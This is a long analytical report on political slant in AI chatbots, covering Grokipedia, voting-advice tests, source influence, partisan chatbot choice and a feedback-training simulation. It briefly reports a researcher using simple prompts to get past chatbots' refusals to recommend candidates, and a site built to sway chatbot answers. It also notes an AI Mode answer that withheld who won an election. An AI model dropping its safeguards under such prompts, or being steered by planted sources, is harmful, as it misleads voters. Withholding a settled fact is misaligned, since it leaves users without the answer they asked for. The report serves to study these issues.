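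A chatbot can also withhold a settled fact. In late October 2026, when some people asked Google's AI Mode who had won the 2020 presidential election, it referred them to the Federal Election Commission's reports instead of naming Joe Biden. *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote* (Novak, 2026) reports that Google said its Gemini app answered more fully and that the company was fixing the problem in AI Mode. The AI Mode reply contained nothing false, but it left users to look up the result themselves.

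### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and presents Grokipedia as the more neutral alternative. The two encyclopedias are easier to compare than two chatbots because every reader of an article sees the same text.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They used ratings by human experts to record the positions of each politician's party on nine subjects, such as economic policy, immigration and populism. They asked four models to judge whether each article was neutral, or slightly or strongly biased for or against the politician. They then tested whether politicians with particular views got more favourable articles.

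Four judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Most of the biased articles in both encyclopedias were too favorable to their subjects. All four judges rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's, although some judges were much stricter than others.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles judged neutral | Wikipedia articles judged neutral |
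|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. On a scale from −2 (strongly biased against) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), an article's rating rose by 0.22 for each standard deviation the politician's party was further to the right. Wikipedia showed no significant effect of this kind. Support for LGBT equality was associated with slightly worse treatment in Grokipedia (−0.10) and slightly better treatment in Wikipedia (+0.08). These tendencies are consistent, but each is only a fraction of one step on the scale.

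Using models as judges makes the result less certain. All four agreed on an article's rating only 24% of the time. On average, they called Wikipedia's articles neutral 9.2 percentage points more often than Grokipedia's, but the gap falls to 5.8 points without Claude. Vlahos and colleagues have not yet checked the ratings against those of human readers.

The judges may also share a bias, which using four of them would not remove. Even Grok rated its own encyclopedia less neutral than Wikipedia, and Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that the slant is in the articles rather than in the judges. But Grok, like the other judges, was presumably trained on text that includes Wikipedia, and may have learned to treat Wikipedia's style as the standard for neutral writing. The definition of neutrality in the instructions also came from Wikipedia's own policy. When the researchers removed that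 definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, about 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, so the definition probably had little effect.

The study measured how articles treat politicians, not whether the articles are accurate. Vlahos and colleagues review earlier research that described Grokipedia as largely derived from Wikipedia, with poorer citations and the greatest differences on political and controversial subjects. Much of that research examined the first version of Grokipedia, whose articles on these politicians averaged about 15,500 words, compared with 6,500 in the version that Vlahos and colleagues tested. The current evidence therefore suggests that the two encyclopedias share much of their material but differ in emphasis. It does not establish how often they contradict each other about a date, a vote or a conviction.

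### Whom to vote for

The clearest split between Grok and a mainstream model appeared in a test of voting advice. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran the test on 21 October 2026, about two weeks before the midterms. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governorships. The prompt contained only the name of the race and the instruction "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Convovo queried both models through their APIs, with web search on, three times for each race.

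The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked out the counts from the data that Convovo published.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Party named most often | Democrats, 1,082 times | Republicans, 952 times |
| Share of answers naming either main party | 97.4% | 91.7% |
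| Share of all answers | 75.3% | 66.2% |

The widely reported figures of 97% and 92% leave out refusals and the few answers that named other candidates, but including them narrows the gap only slightly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study: Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's coverage, the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. Both often chose against the local favourite. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

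Their searches may help explain the split. Grok's results included non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but also a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Posts or pages from X appeared in 41%. Parikh argues that a model's search terms already express values, because choosing them requires deciding which issues matter before comparing the candidates.

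When the researchers switched search off, Grok mostly stopped choosing. In a pilot, it declined in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). In the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441, while GPT did so in only 43. The full test both removed search and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question, and the party labels could themselves have prompted refusals. The results therefore don't establish that the web pages made Grok favor Republican candidates, which would take a test that changed only one of these things.

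Grok's answers may also reflect instructions that the researchers could not read. Convovo added no system prompt, yet every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. These could be harmless directions for using the search tool or something more political. Because the test measured the model, the hidden text and the search system together, it cannot show which of the three made Grok favour Republicans.

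OpenAI replied that the API does not reflect people's experience of ChatGPT, which it says it designed to be objective by default, and noted that the prompt had demanded a recommendation. The consumer versions of both ChatGPT and Grok refused to answer the same question. CITP's pre-election audit, in which ChatGPT rarely recommended a candidate, supports OpenAI's response. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that Parikh later used simple prompts to get around the refusals, and that the apps' choices largely matched the earlier ones. Few voters would do this. The result matters more for companies that build products on the API, since those products do not automatically include ChatGPT's safeguards.

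Grok's preference for Republicans may also be recent. On election day in November 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the Media Research Center, complained that Grok was recommending Democrats. Grok had praised Abigail Spanberger in Virginia and picked the Democratic nominees in six New York City races, including Zohran Mamdani. These examples were hand-picked and came from a different version of Grok, so they do not prove that its politics reversed within a year, but they are a reason not to treat the 92% as permanent.

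Convovo found a large split in the models' recommendations, but a recommendation is also a value judgement, so the split does not show that the models disagreed about facts. Convovo did not test whether they described the candidates' records differently.

### How sources shape the answers

Two identical models could give different facts if one found better pages when it searched the web. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models from four companies tried to predict how PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 political claims. The models struggled with the task, but carefully chosen evidence helped.

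Chatbots do not reliably find such evidence on their own. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in September 2026 that chatbots had cited partisan sites made to look like local newspapers in 48.2% of 168 answers. A partisan site can report a council vote correctly, so citing one is not in itself an error. But the site's owners choose which votes to report, and a reader who sees what looks like a local paper among the links has little reason to suspect this.

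One person can have a similar influence. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, an election site that Ben Torres Ezrick made with AI to influence chatbots. In tests by The Washington Post that the article quotes, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established non-profit voter guides, but in a second round of tests it also began linking to the site frequently.

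A shared source like this makes rival chatbots' answers more alike. If ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude all rely on the Ballot Brief, their users will get the same facts and the same mistakes. Other chatbots can also pick up material from branded products. Vlahos and colleagues cite a January 2026 Guardian report that ChatGPT had begun to use Grokipedia as a source, so people who would never choose Grok may still read some of what it writes.

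Evidence from Japan shows how strongly models can converge. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) invented voters who differed in sex, region and, in most cases, their view on one policy. During the campaign for the February 2026 general election, they asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of 11 parties each voter should support. The models could search the web and received 36,300 queries in total.

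The voter's policy view affected the answer far more than anything else. When a voter opposed changing Japan's pacifist constitution, the chance that a model would recommend the Communist Party rose by between 37 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Other left-wing parties held the same position, but all five models favoured the Communists for left-leaning voters. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, later did the same. When the prompt mentioned no policy, three of the five often recommended the governing conservative Liberal Democratic Party.

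Miyazaki and Hall attribute the Communists' advantage to what AI systems can access. The party's website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, are open to these systems, while major Japanese news organisations block the programs that collect text for AI. The models also frequently classed *Akahata* as independent news. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a simple mistake, since *Akahata* calls itself a newspaper and looks like one.

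The study's own data suggest that access is only part of the explanation. Party websites were the main type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. When Grok searched only the web, it relied most often on national newspapers, the main type of source in 48.0% of its answers. Yet opposition to constitutional change raised Grok's recommendations of the Communist Party by 97 points, compared with 66 for GPT-5 Mini. If the type of source decided the recommendation, GPT-5 Mini should have shown the larger increase. The models may have learned in training to associate the party with these positions.

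Giving Grok access to X as well as the web changed little. The Liberal Democrats lost 1.4 percentage points and the Communists 1.0, mostly to smaller parties. The small left-wing party Reiwa gained the most, 1.9 points. X is the most widely used social network in Japan, and politicians of every kind use it, so posts there may not push Grok to the right the way an American might expect. Because the effect of a source depends on who publishes there, the American results may not hold elsewhere.

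### Large gaps in advice, smaller ones in checkable facts

Chatbots disagree much more about advice than about facts, although the studies use different measures and their percentages are not strictly comparable. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten, while Grok and Perplexity flatly contradicted each other on about one disputed post in seven. Differences of emphasis, like those between Grokipedia and Wikipedia, are widespread but mostly modest. Chatbots can also use very different sources, but this need not lead to different recommendations, as the Japanese models show.

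This is somewhat reassuring about Grok, but not about the smaller brands. Renault and colleagues, Wack and Warren, and Convovo did not test Gab's Arya or Brighteon's Enoch, the products most likely to give different facts, for instance about the Holocaust or vaccines. Few people may use them, but a conservative who left ChatGPT for one of them could encounter much larger differences in facts than one who switched to Grok.

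## Whether people choose chatbots for political reasons

Democrats and Republicans tend to pick different chatbots when an experiment offers them several at once. In everyday use their choices overlap far more, because about nine in ten Americans who use chatbots use ChatGPT. Some people do choose for political reasons, which can include disliking a company or its owner as well as disliking its chatbot's answers.

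### An experiment with four chatbots

The most direct evidence is an experiment in *Political identity drives choice of large language models*, a working paper by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026). Several of the same researchers summarise it in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one of the systems when accurate answers would earn them money. The researchers randomised whether each participant saw brand names or neutral labels, and whether political or general-knowledge questions came first.

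Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid task. 71% of participants returned to a system they had preferred earlier.

The payment matters because people sometimes use surveys to show support for their own side. A participant who picks Grok just to annoy liberals loses money if Grok gets the answers wrong. Since the gap was wider in the paid task, most of the partisan choices were probably sincere. The money did not necessarily widen the gap, because participants also knew the four systems better by then. A sincere choice can still be partisan if a Republican expects Grok to be more accurate because of its reputation.

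Törnberg and colleagues translate the gaps into a measure of how strongly politics affects choice. They simplify the decision to two chatbots, one closer to the person's own politics than the other, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Let 2*d* be the difference between the person's distances from the two chatbots, and let *α* be the person's sensitivity to political fit. The probability of choosing the closer chatbot is then

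*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*αd*)).

If people in both parties behave this way, the gap between the parties is *g* = 2*P* − 1, which equals tanh(*αd*). The researchers did not measure *d*, so they tried two values.

| Task | Party gap | Share choosing the closer chatbot | *α* if *d* = 0.10 | *α* if *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.3 points | About 55% | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| Later, paid | 19.9 points | About 60% | 2.02 | 4.03 |

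On this simplified account, about four in ten participants chose the chatbot further from their politics even in the paid task, so politics influenced the choice but did not determine it. The last two columns also show that the same gap can have two explanations. People may care a great deal about small political differences between chatbots, or care less but see larger differences. The first is more worrying, because people that sensitive would sort themselves much more if the chatbots' politics moved further apart.

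The researchers could randomise the labels but not the participants' party. Republicans and Democrats also differ in age, education and the social networks they use, and any of these could affect which chatbot a person likes.

### Brand names and content

The neutral labels were meant to separate the effect of a chatbot's name from that of its answers. If Republicans still favoured Grok without knowing it was Grok, they would have to be responding to its answers. If the gap appeared only when people saw the names, reputation would be the better explanation.

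Brand names clearly affected loyalty. Törnberg and colleagues express loyalty as a bonus, *ρ*, for returning to the same system. For four systems and a probability *p* of repeating a choice, *ρ* = ln(3*p* / (1 − *p*)). Their estimates are 1.72 for neutral labels and 2.31 for brand names, which correspond to repeat rates of about 65% and 77%, compared with 25% for random choice. Most participants therefore returned because of the answers alone, and the names raised the repeat rate by about 12 percentage points.

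People might be loyal to a chatbot for reasons other than politics, such as Claude's clear writing or Grok's brevity. Törnberg and colleagues report the party gaps without separating participants who saw the chatbots' names from those who did not, so their figures cannot show how much of the political sorting came from the brand.

Other experiments suggest that the brand matters. When Renault and colleagues told people that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split by party. Stray and colleagues hid the chatbots' names and found that conservatives liked Grok's answers no better than GPT's, so the answers alone probably don't draw many conservatives away from ChatGPT.

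Content could still produce a party gap by putting liberals off. In the same study, liberals liked Grok's answers less than those of the other models. If liberals avoided Grok for that reason and conservatives had no preference, Republicans would be more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, even though it had attracted no extra Republicans. To tell whether Grok is attracting Republicans or putting off Democrats, researchers need to know what share of each party uses each chatbot, not just the difference between the parties.

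A chatbot without a partisan reputation may have an advantage over human advisers. People tend to avoid sources from outside their own social group, even when group membership is irrelevant to the task. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, whose first study surveyed 1,054 American adults, concludes that AI can overcome this bias. A developer that advertises its chatbot as an alternative to "woke" competitors risks losing that advantage with half the public.

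### Which chatbots the parties use

Outside experiments, Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots at all. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February, in which 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats said they used chatbots. Both figures include independents who lean towards the party. Use varied far more by age and income. It fell from 66% among adults under 30 to 23% among those 65 and older, and rose from 41% among people with lower incomes to 66% among those with upper incomes.

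The parties differ more in their attitudes to AI companies. In the same survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier there had been no meaningful difference. Democrats are still no less likely than Republicans to use chatbots.

Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of adults who ever use each brand. It breaks the figures down by age but not by party.

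| Chatbot | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% | 37% | 19% |
| Gemini | 24% | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 17% | 17% | 19% | 10% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Grok | 8% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 7% | 1% | 1% |

The totals still limit how far Republicans and Democrats can have split between different chatbots. Only about 5% of adults use some chatbot but not ChatGPT. Republicans and people who lean Republican make up nearly half of American adults, so even if everyone in that 5% were a Republican, about three in four Republican chatbot users would still use ChatGPT. If every Grok user were a Republican, more than six in ten Republican chatbot users would still not use it. The parties almost certainly overlap more than this, since some Grok users and some chatbot users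 who don't use ChatGPT are Democrats.

Westwood and colleagues asked Americans to rate chatbot answers without seeing the brand, and the raters perceived the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models. Yet most Republicans who use chatbots use OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that perceived slant decides which chatbot people use. Republican users may not notice the slant in their own conversations, or they may notice and not care enough to leave.

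Many people also use more than one chatbot. The shares in the table add up to 116% of adults, although only 49% use any chatbot, so the average user has tried more than two of the seven. A conservative who asks Grok about immigration may ask ChatGPT for a recipe or a letter to the bank. Pew asked whether people "ever use" each chatbot, so its figures count both equally and don't show which one people consult about politics. People may therefore sort themselves more narrowly, sharing a general-purpose chatbot but taking political questions elsewhere. The clearest sign of this is that people who ask Grok for fact-checks on X and people who ask Perplexity lean toward opposite parties.

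### When a party gap is not about politics

A difference between the parties can also arise without any political motive. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) studied AI use at work with data from the Gallup Workforce Panel, a survey of American workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used it frequently. Democrats also used AI for a broader range of tasks.

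When Bloom and Makridis compared people with similar education, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in frequent AI use was no longer statistically significant. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, the gap reversed, with Republicans slightly more likely to use AI frequently. The original gap arose because Democrats more often worked in jobs suited to AI and for employers who encouraged its use.

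The study measured how much people used AI, not which brand they chose, but the same caution applies to brands. Ten percent of adults under 30 use Claude, compared with 1% of those 65 and older. Young Americans are also more likely to be Democrats, so Claude's users could be disproportionately Democratic even if none of them considered politics when choosing it. Republicans might likewise come across Grok more often because they spend more time on X. Researchers would need to compare Democrats and Republicans with the same age, education, occupation and social media habits before attributing a difference in brand choice to politics.

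A partisan gap in chatbot use would matter even if its cause were not political. If Democrats used Claude because their employers paid for it and Republicans used Grok because it came with X, the two groups would still receive different answers. But making a chatbot more neutral would not win back users who had left for those reasons.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The most prominent political campaign against a chatbot came from critics of the Trump administration. According to Axios (2026), Anthropic infuriated the administration early that year by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to develop autonomous weapons. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Opponents of that agreement called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and some users moved to Claude.

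They objected to OpenAI's conduct in a dispute over what the government could do with AI models, not to what ChatGPT told people about taxes, crime or immigration. Someone who left ChatGPT over the agreement made a political choice, but not because they thought its answers were slanted. Those who switched to Claude moved to another mainstream product, not to a chatbot with an opposing outlook. In The Washington Post's test, Claude was much less likely than ChatGPT to give only left-leaning arguments, so a liberal who switched would probably have seen conservative arguments more often.

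A boycott over conduct can still sort users by party, and it would change the partisan makeup of a small chatbot's audience much more than a large one's. Pew finished its interviews just before OpenAI announced the agreement, so its figures can serve as a baseline. Suppose one in 20 of ChatGPT's American users left for Claude, all of them Democrats who had never used Claude before. ChatGPT's reach would fall from 44% of adults to about 42%, while Claude's would rise from 6% to about 8%. If each chatbot had started with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, Democrats would now make up about 47% of ChatGPT's users and 63% of Claude's.

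The example also shows why a surge in downloads can mislead. Claude's audience would grow by a third if a few per cent of ChatGPT's users started using it. App-store rankings and download figures include people who open an app once and people who keep using ChatGPT as well. To show a lasting move, researchers would have to follow the same people for several months and find that they used Claude more and ChatGPT less.

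By May, the dispute had not made Anthropic a partisan brand among the general public. Axios reports that the company ranked 15th in its annual Harris poll on the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America, with a gap of only one point between Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI ranked 68th. Democrats did prefer Claude in the choice experiment, but the two results are compatible, because people can respect a company without using its product, and only a small minority of Americans had used Claude. Still, the poll is a reason to doubt that a public fight with a Republican administration was enough to drive Republicans away.

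In the same poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. If this trend continues, political objections to chatbots may come increasingly from the left and concern jobs, surveillance and the companies' ties to the government. Those objections could reduce liberals' use of particular products, or of AI altogether, without creating demand for a chatbot that gives a left-wing version of the facts.

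### Little sign of a conservative exodus

Conservatives complain most about slanted answers, so it would be better evidence that slant drives people away if large numbers of them left ChatGPT for Grok or Arya. ChatGPT's growth gives little sign of this. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults using it rose from 34% to 44% in a year, during the Republican campaign against "woke AI". Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may account for part of the increase. New users could also have hidden some departures, but too few to stop ChatGPT from growing substantially.

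Grok grew too in the first quarter of 2026, but SpaceX's worldwide figures do not show where the new users came from. Some may have been conservatives who had given up on ChatGPT. Others were already on X and tried a feature they saw there, and many probably kept using their other chatbots. The estimated fall in the following quarter suggests that some newcomers left.

A move to Arya would be harder to detect, and a small number of committed users could have made one without appearing in any national survey. Pew's table does not include Arya, and if 1% of adults used it, a survey of Pew's size would reach only about 50 of them, too few to say much about their politics or which chatbots they used before. Gab's claims about its own growth are unsupported, so they can't show whether users moved either.

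### Price, quality, habit and bundling

Most people have little reason to choose a chatbot by its politics because they seldom discuss politics with it. Zu found political content in only 3.9% of conversations. Even in those, only 9.4% of the political messages involved opinions or arguments, while 64.7% asked for information or explanation, 13.0% for writing or drafting, and 11.8% for work on documents.

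Political conversations were much more common, at 18.7%, among those that users chose to share by public link. People who post screenshots of biased answers are therefore probably more political than the typical user. Their complaints can attract journalists and politicians even if most people change products for other reasons.

Convenience seems to strongly influence which chatbots people use. The three most widely used chatbots after ChatGPT come with products people already have. Gemini is part of Google's search and phone software, Copilot comes with Windows and Office, and Meta AI appears in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Copilot is the only chatbot in Pew's table that people aged 50 to 64 use more than adults under 30 do, which is unsurprising for a tool that many people first use at work. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work,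 where the employer may have chosen the product.

Bundling chatbots with other products can encourage or prevent political sorting. Google and Microsoft serve people of every political persuasion, so their chatbots reach mixed audiences by default. Grok's audience could become less mixed if liberals continued to leave X, because Grok would lose them as users even if they had no objection to its answers.

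Price probably matters less to casual users than to heavy users, since all the leading chatbots have free versions. People who use a chatbot for hours a day must weigh subscription costs and usage limits. Few people pay for several subscriptions, so heavy users are more likely to settle on one product. But they would also be the most likely to notice if a chatbot that shared their politics wrote worse code or made more mistakes.

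Habit then keeps many people where they are. The 71% repeat rate in the choice experiment came from a setting with no barriers to switching. In ordinary use, a person who switches loses a chatbot that may have learned a lot about them. CITP gives the example of ChatGPT remembering where a user works and using this when asked for voting advice. The longer someone has used a chatbot, the more they have to explain again to a competitor. But Törnberg and colleagues warn against treating repeat choice as pure inertia, because it can also reflect quality, attachment to a brand or political fit.

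Quality is the hardest reason to separate from politics. A conservative who says that Grok is more accurate may have compared it with another chatbot on technical questions, or may think it is accurate because it agrees with them. Paying people for correct answers does not solve this problem, since they still choose the chatbot they believe is right. Researchers could instead show participants each chatbot's record on neutral questions before they choose. If the difference between the parties' choices disappeared, beliefs about quality would explain most of it. If it remained, that would be better evidence of a political preference.

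Surveys suggest that people who avoid chatbots do so mainly for nonpolitical reasons. In Pew's survey, six in ten non-users named lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third named not knowing how to use chatbots, and fewer than one in five named fear of being judged. But Pew did not include political bias among the five reasons it offered, and some people who worry about inaccurate answers may mean biased ones.

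### Whether perceived slant makes people switch

None of these studies shows that perceived slant causes people to switch chatbots. In the choice experiment, party predicted which chatbot people picked when several were available. In the blind ratings, people perceived slant, and Republicans in one of those studies said they would be modestly more interested in using models told to be neutral. Neither type of study followed people who thought their chatbot was slanted to see whether they stopped using it.

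A survey of people who had already switched would not settle the question either. Someone who began using Grok because it was on X might later adopt Musk's complaints about ChatGPT and give them as the reason for switching. The switch would then have caused the perception of slant. People also have several reasons at once, and they may prefer to tell a pollster that the old chatbot was biased than that the new one was free.

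Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work. They trained models on feedback from different parties but did not test whether people would sort themselves between the resulting models. They suggest offering people a blind choice between the two versions, which would show whether people respond to differences in content when they cannot see a brand. However, participants in a short experiment would not have to give up the habits and stored memories that keep real users with one chatbot.

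A developer could run a more realistic test by giving a random half of its users a version with less slant and keeping everything else the same. If conservatives given the more neutral version stayed longer than those given the original, the slant must have been driving some of them away. The developer would also need to check whether those who left had moved to another chatbot or stopped using chatbots.

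## How feedback from users can push chatbots apart

Political sorting would matter more if it also changed the chatbots. If a developer trains its model on feedback from users who mostly support one party, the model may come to suit that party better, attract more of its supporters and then learn from their feedback too. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral. "Alignment" means training a model to behave as people want, and "centrifugal" describes the chatbots' movement away from the centre.

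The spiral has three requirements. Politics must affect which chatbot people choose, as it did in the experiment with four chatbots. Feedback from a lopsided audience must change a model's answers, even on questions that its training did not cover. And users must notice the change and choose differently because of it. Törnberg and colleagues tested the second requirement by training models, but they did not test the third. They then simulated what would happen if all three held.

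### Training two copies of a model on opposite parties

Each run of the experiment began with two identical copies of an openly available model. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The audiences were synthetic. A program produced their feedback from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions that records how Democrats and Republicans answered. The procedure had four steps:

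1. The original model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions that sharply divide the parties. Each answer had to pick one of the survey's options.
2. For each question, the program created 50 synthetic users and drew each one's party from the 90/10 mix.
3. Each synthetic user preferred the answer whose option was most popular with their party, and rejected the one whose option was least popular.
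4. The researchers trained each copy on its own audience's pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

For example, if Democrats most often said that gun laws should be stricter and least often that they should be looser, every synthetic Democrat would prefer an answer calling for stricter laws to one calling for looser laws. Both copies started from the same questions and candidate answers, so only the audience differed.

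The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). Older methods first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. DPO trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than in the original model. Once training has moved a pair's two answers far apart in likelihood, that pair has little further effect, which helps to keep the chatbot close to the original. The method uses only the fact that someone preferred one answer to the other, whatever their reason.

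The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions that also divide the parties, without mentioning the user's politics. They repeated the process five times for each of three models. The table shows how often the two copies chose different answers, along with figures from a separate comparison that used lighter training.

| Model | Parameters | Disagreement after the main training | Disagreement after lighter training |
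|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 20.6% | Not tested |

In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. For any one model, the chance of this happening in all five runs by luck is 1 in 32. This consistency is better evidence than the percentages in the table. The study had no pairs of copies with the same audience, so some of the disagreement may be random variation between training runs.

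The political shift was also smaller than the percentages suggest. Törnberg and colleagues score each answer by the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans who did. Judging from the figures they used to set up their simulation, the two copies' average scores differed by only about 2 to 5 percentage points after the stronger training. Many of the changed answers must therefore have moved to an option with a similar score, or in the opposite direction from the one expected.

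Some of the effect spread to subjects that the feedback had not covered. The researchers left one of four subjects, such as economic policy and welfare, out of the training and tested the copies on that subject alone. Qwen's copies still disagreed on 39.8% of the questions and kept about two-thirds of the original political gap. With another prompt format, they disagreed on 33.7% and kept more than four-fifths of the gap. The other models were less consistent. Mistral showed a stable partisan shift mainly on economic policy and welfare, while the direction of GPT-OSS's changes varied with the subject and the prompt. Graham and colleagues found similarly uneven results when they fine-tuned models on economics answers.

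### More feedback and mixed feedback

The researchers used a smaller version of Qwen, with half a billion parameters, to vary the feedback with less computing power. They first increased the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 20 and then to 50, keeping the questions and the partisan mix the same. Disagreement between the copies rose from 20.6% to 26.9% and then 32.9%. A one-sided audience can therefore have a larger effect as it grows, even if its opinions don't become more extreme.

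They then replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population, which is called pooling. The middle column of the table shows the rough partisan mix for each level of pooling, assuming the two parties are equal in size.

| Share of pooled feedback | Approximate split of each copy's audience | Disagreement on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90/10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 | 21.3% |
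| 50% | 70/30 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60/40 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 50/50 | 3.8% |

The fourth row is closest to what people did in the choice experiment, where the wider of the two party gaps implies an audience split of about 60/40. At that level the copies still disagreed on one question in ten, but the disagreement was hardly partisan. The average difference in party score was 5.7 percentage points with separate feedback, 0.9 points with full pooling, and slightly lower than that with 75% pooling. The researchers ran each condition only once, so differences this small may be noise. Still, the results suggest that the 90/10 split accounts for much of the effect.

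With full pooling, both copies drew their feedback from the same population, yet they disagreed on 3.8% of the questions. This roughly indicates how much disagreement chance alone can produce. Lighter training of the larger Qwen and Mistral models led to about as little disagreement.

### The simulation

Törnberg and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of choice and training with an agent-based model, in which many simple actors follow fixed rules. The model has 5,000 users and four chatbots, each with a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around +0.4, and their positions never change. The chatbots start close to zero, with small random differences.

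In each round, every user chooses a chatbot. The appeal of chatbot *m* to user *i* is

*U* = −*α*|*xᵢ* − *zₘ*| + *ρ* (the last term applies only if the user chose *m* in the previous round).

Here *xᵢ* is the user's position, *zₘ* is the chatbot's position, and the vertical bars give the distance between them. As in the choice experiment, *α* is the user's sensitivity to political fit and *ρ* is a bonus for returning to the same chatbot. The probability that the user chooses *m* is e^*U* for that chatbot divided by the sum of e^*U* over all four, so the user is more likely, but never certain, to choose a closer chatbot.

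Each chatbot then learns from the users who chose it. Its new position is

*z*′ = *z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*.

In this rule, *z* is the chatbot's old position and *f* is the average feedback from its audience. Each user's feedback equals their position plus random noise. *η* (eta) is the fraction of the distance towards its audience that the chatbot moves in one round. *λ* (lambda) is the strength of regularisation, which means any technique that restrains training. Here, regularisation pulls every chatbot back towards zero.

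With the main settings of *α* = 4, *η* = 0.05, *λ* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 0, the chatbots moved apart over 100 rounds and their audiences became more partisan. The chatbots' starting positions almost completely determined their final positions, with a correlation of 0.974. A chatbot that began slightly to the right usually ended up further right, although no developer in the simulation chose a political position.

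The researchers checked that learning from separate audiences caused the split. When they shuffled the feedback among the chatbots before each update but left users' choices unchanged, the split largely disappeared. Giving every chatbot the same pooled feedback also suppressed it, and stronger regularisation weakened it. The split was stronger when users tended to return to the same chatbot.

### When small differences grow

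A simplified version with only two chatbots, which is not part of the study, makes it easier to see what the outcome depends on. Half the users are at +0.4 and half at −0.4. One chatbot is at +*z* and the other at −*z*, where *z* is less than 0.4. There is no random noise and no bonus for returning.

For a user at +0.4, the nearer chatbot is closer by 2*z*. The choice rule then gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2*αz*)) that the user picks it. Users at −0.4 mirror this, so the average position of the right-hand chatbot's audience is 0.4 tanh(*αz*), where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as *αz* grows. Putting this into the update rule gives

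*z*′ = *z* + *η*(0.4 tanh(*αz*) − *z*) − *λz*.

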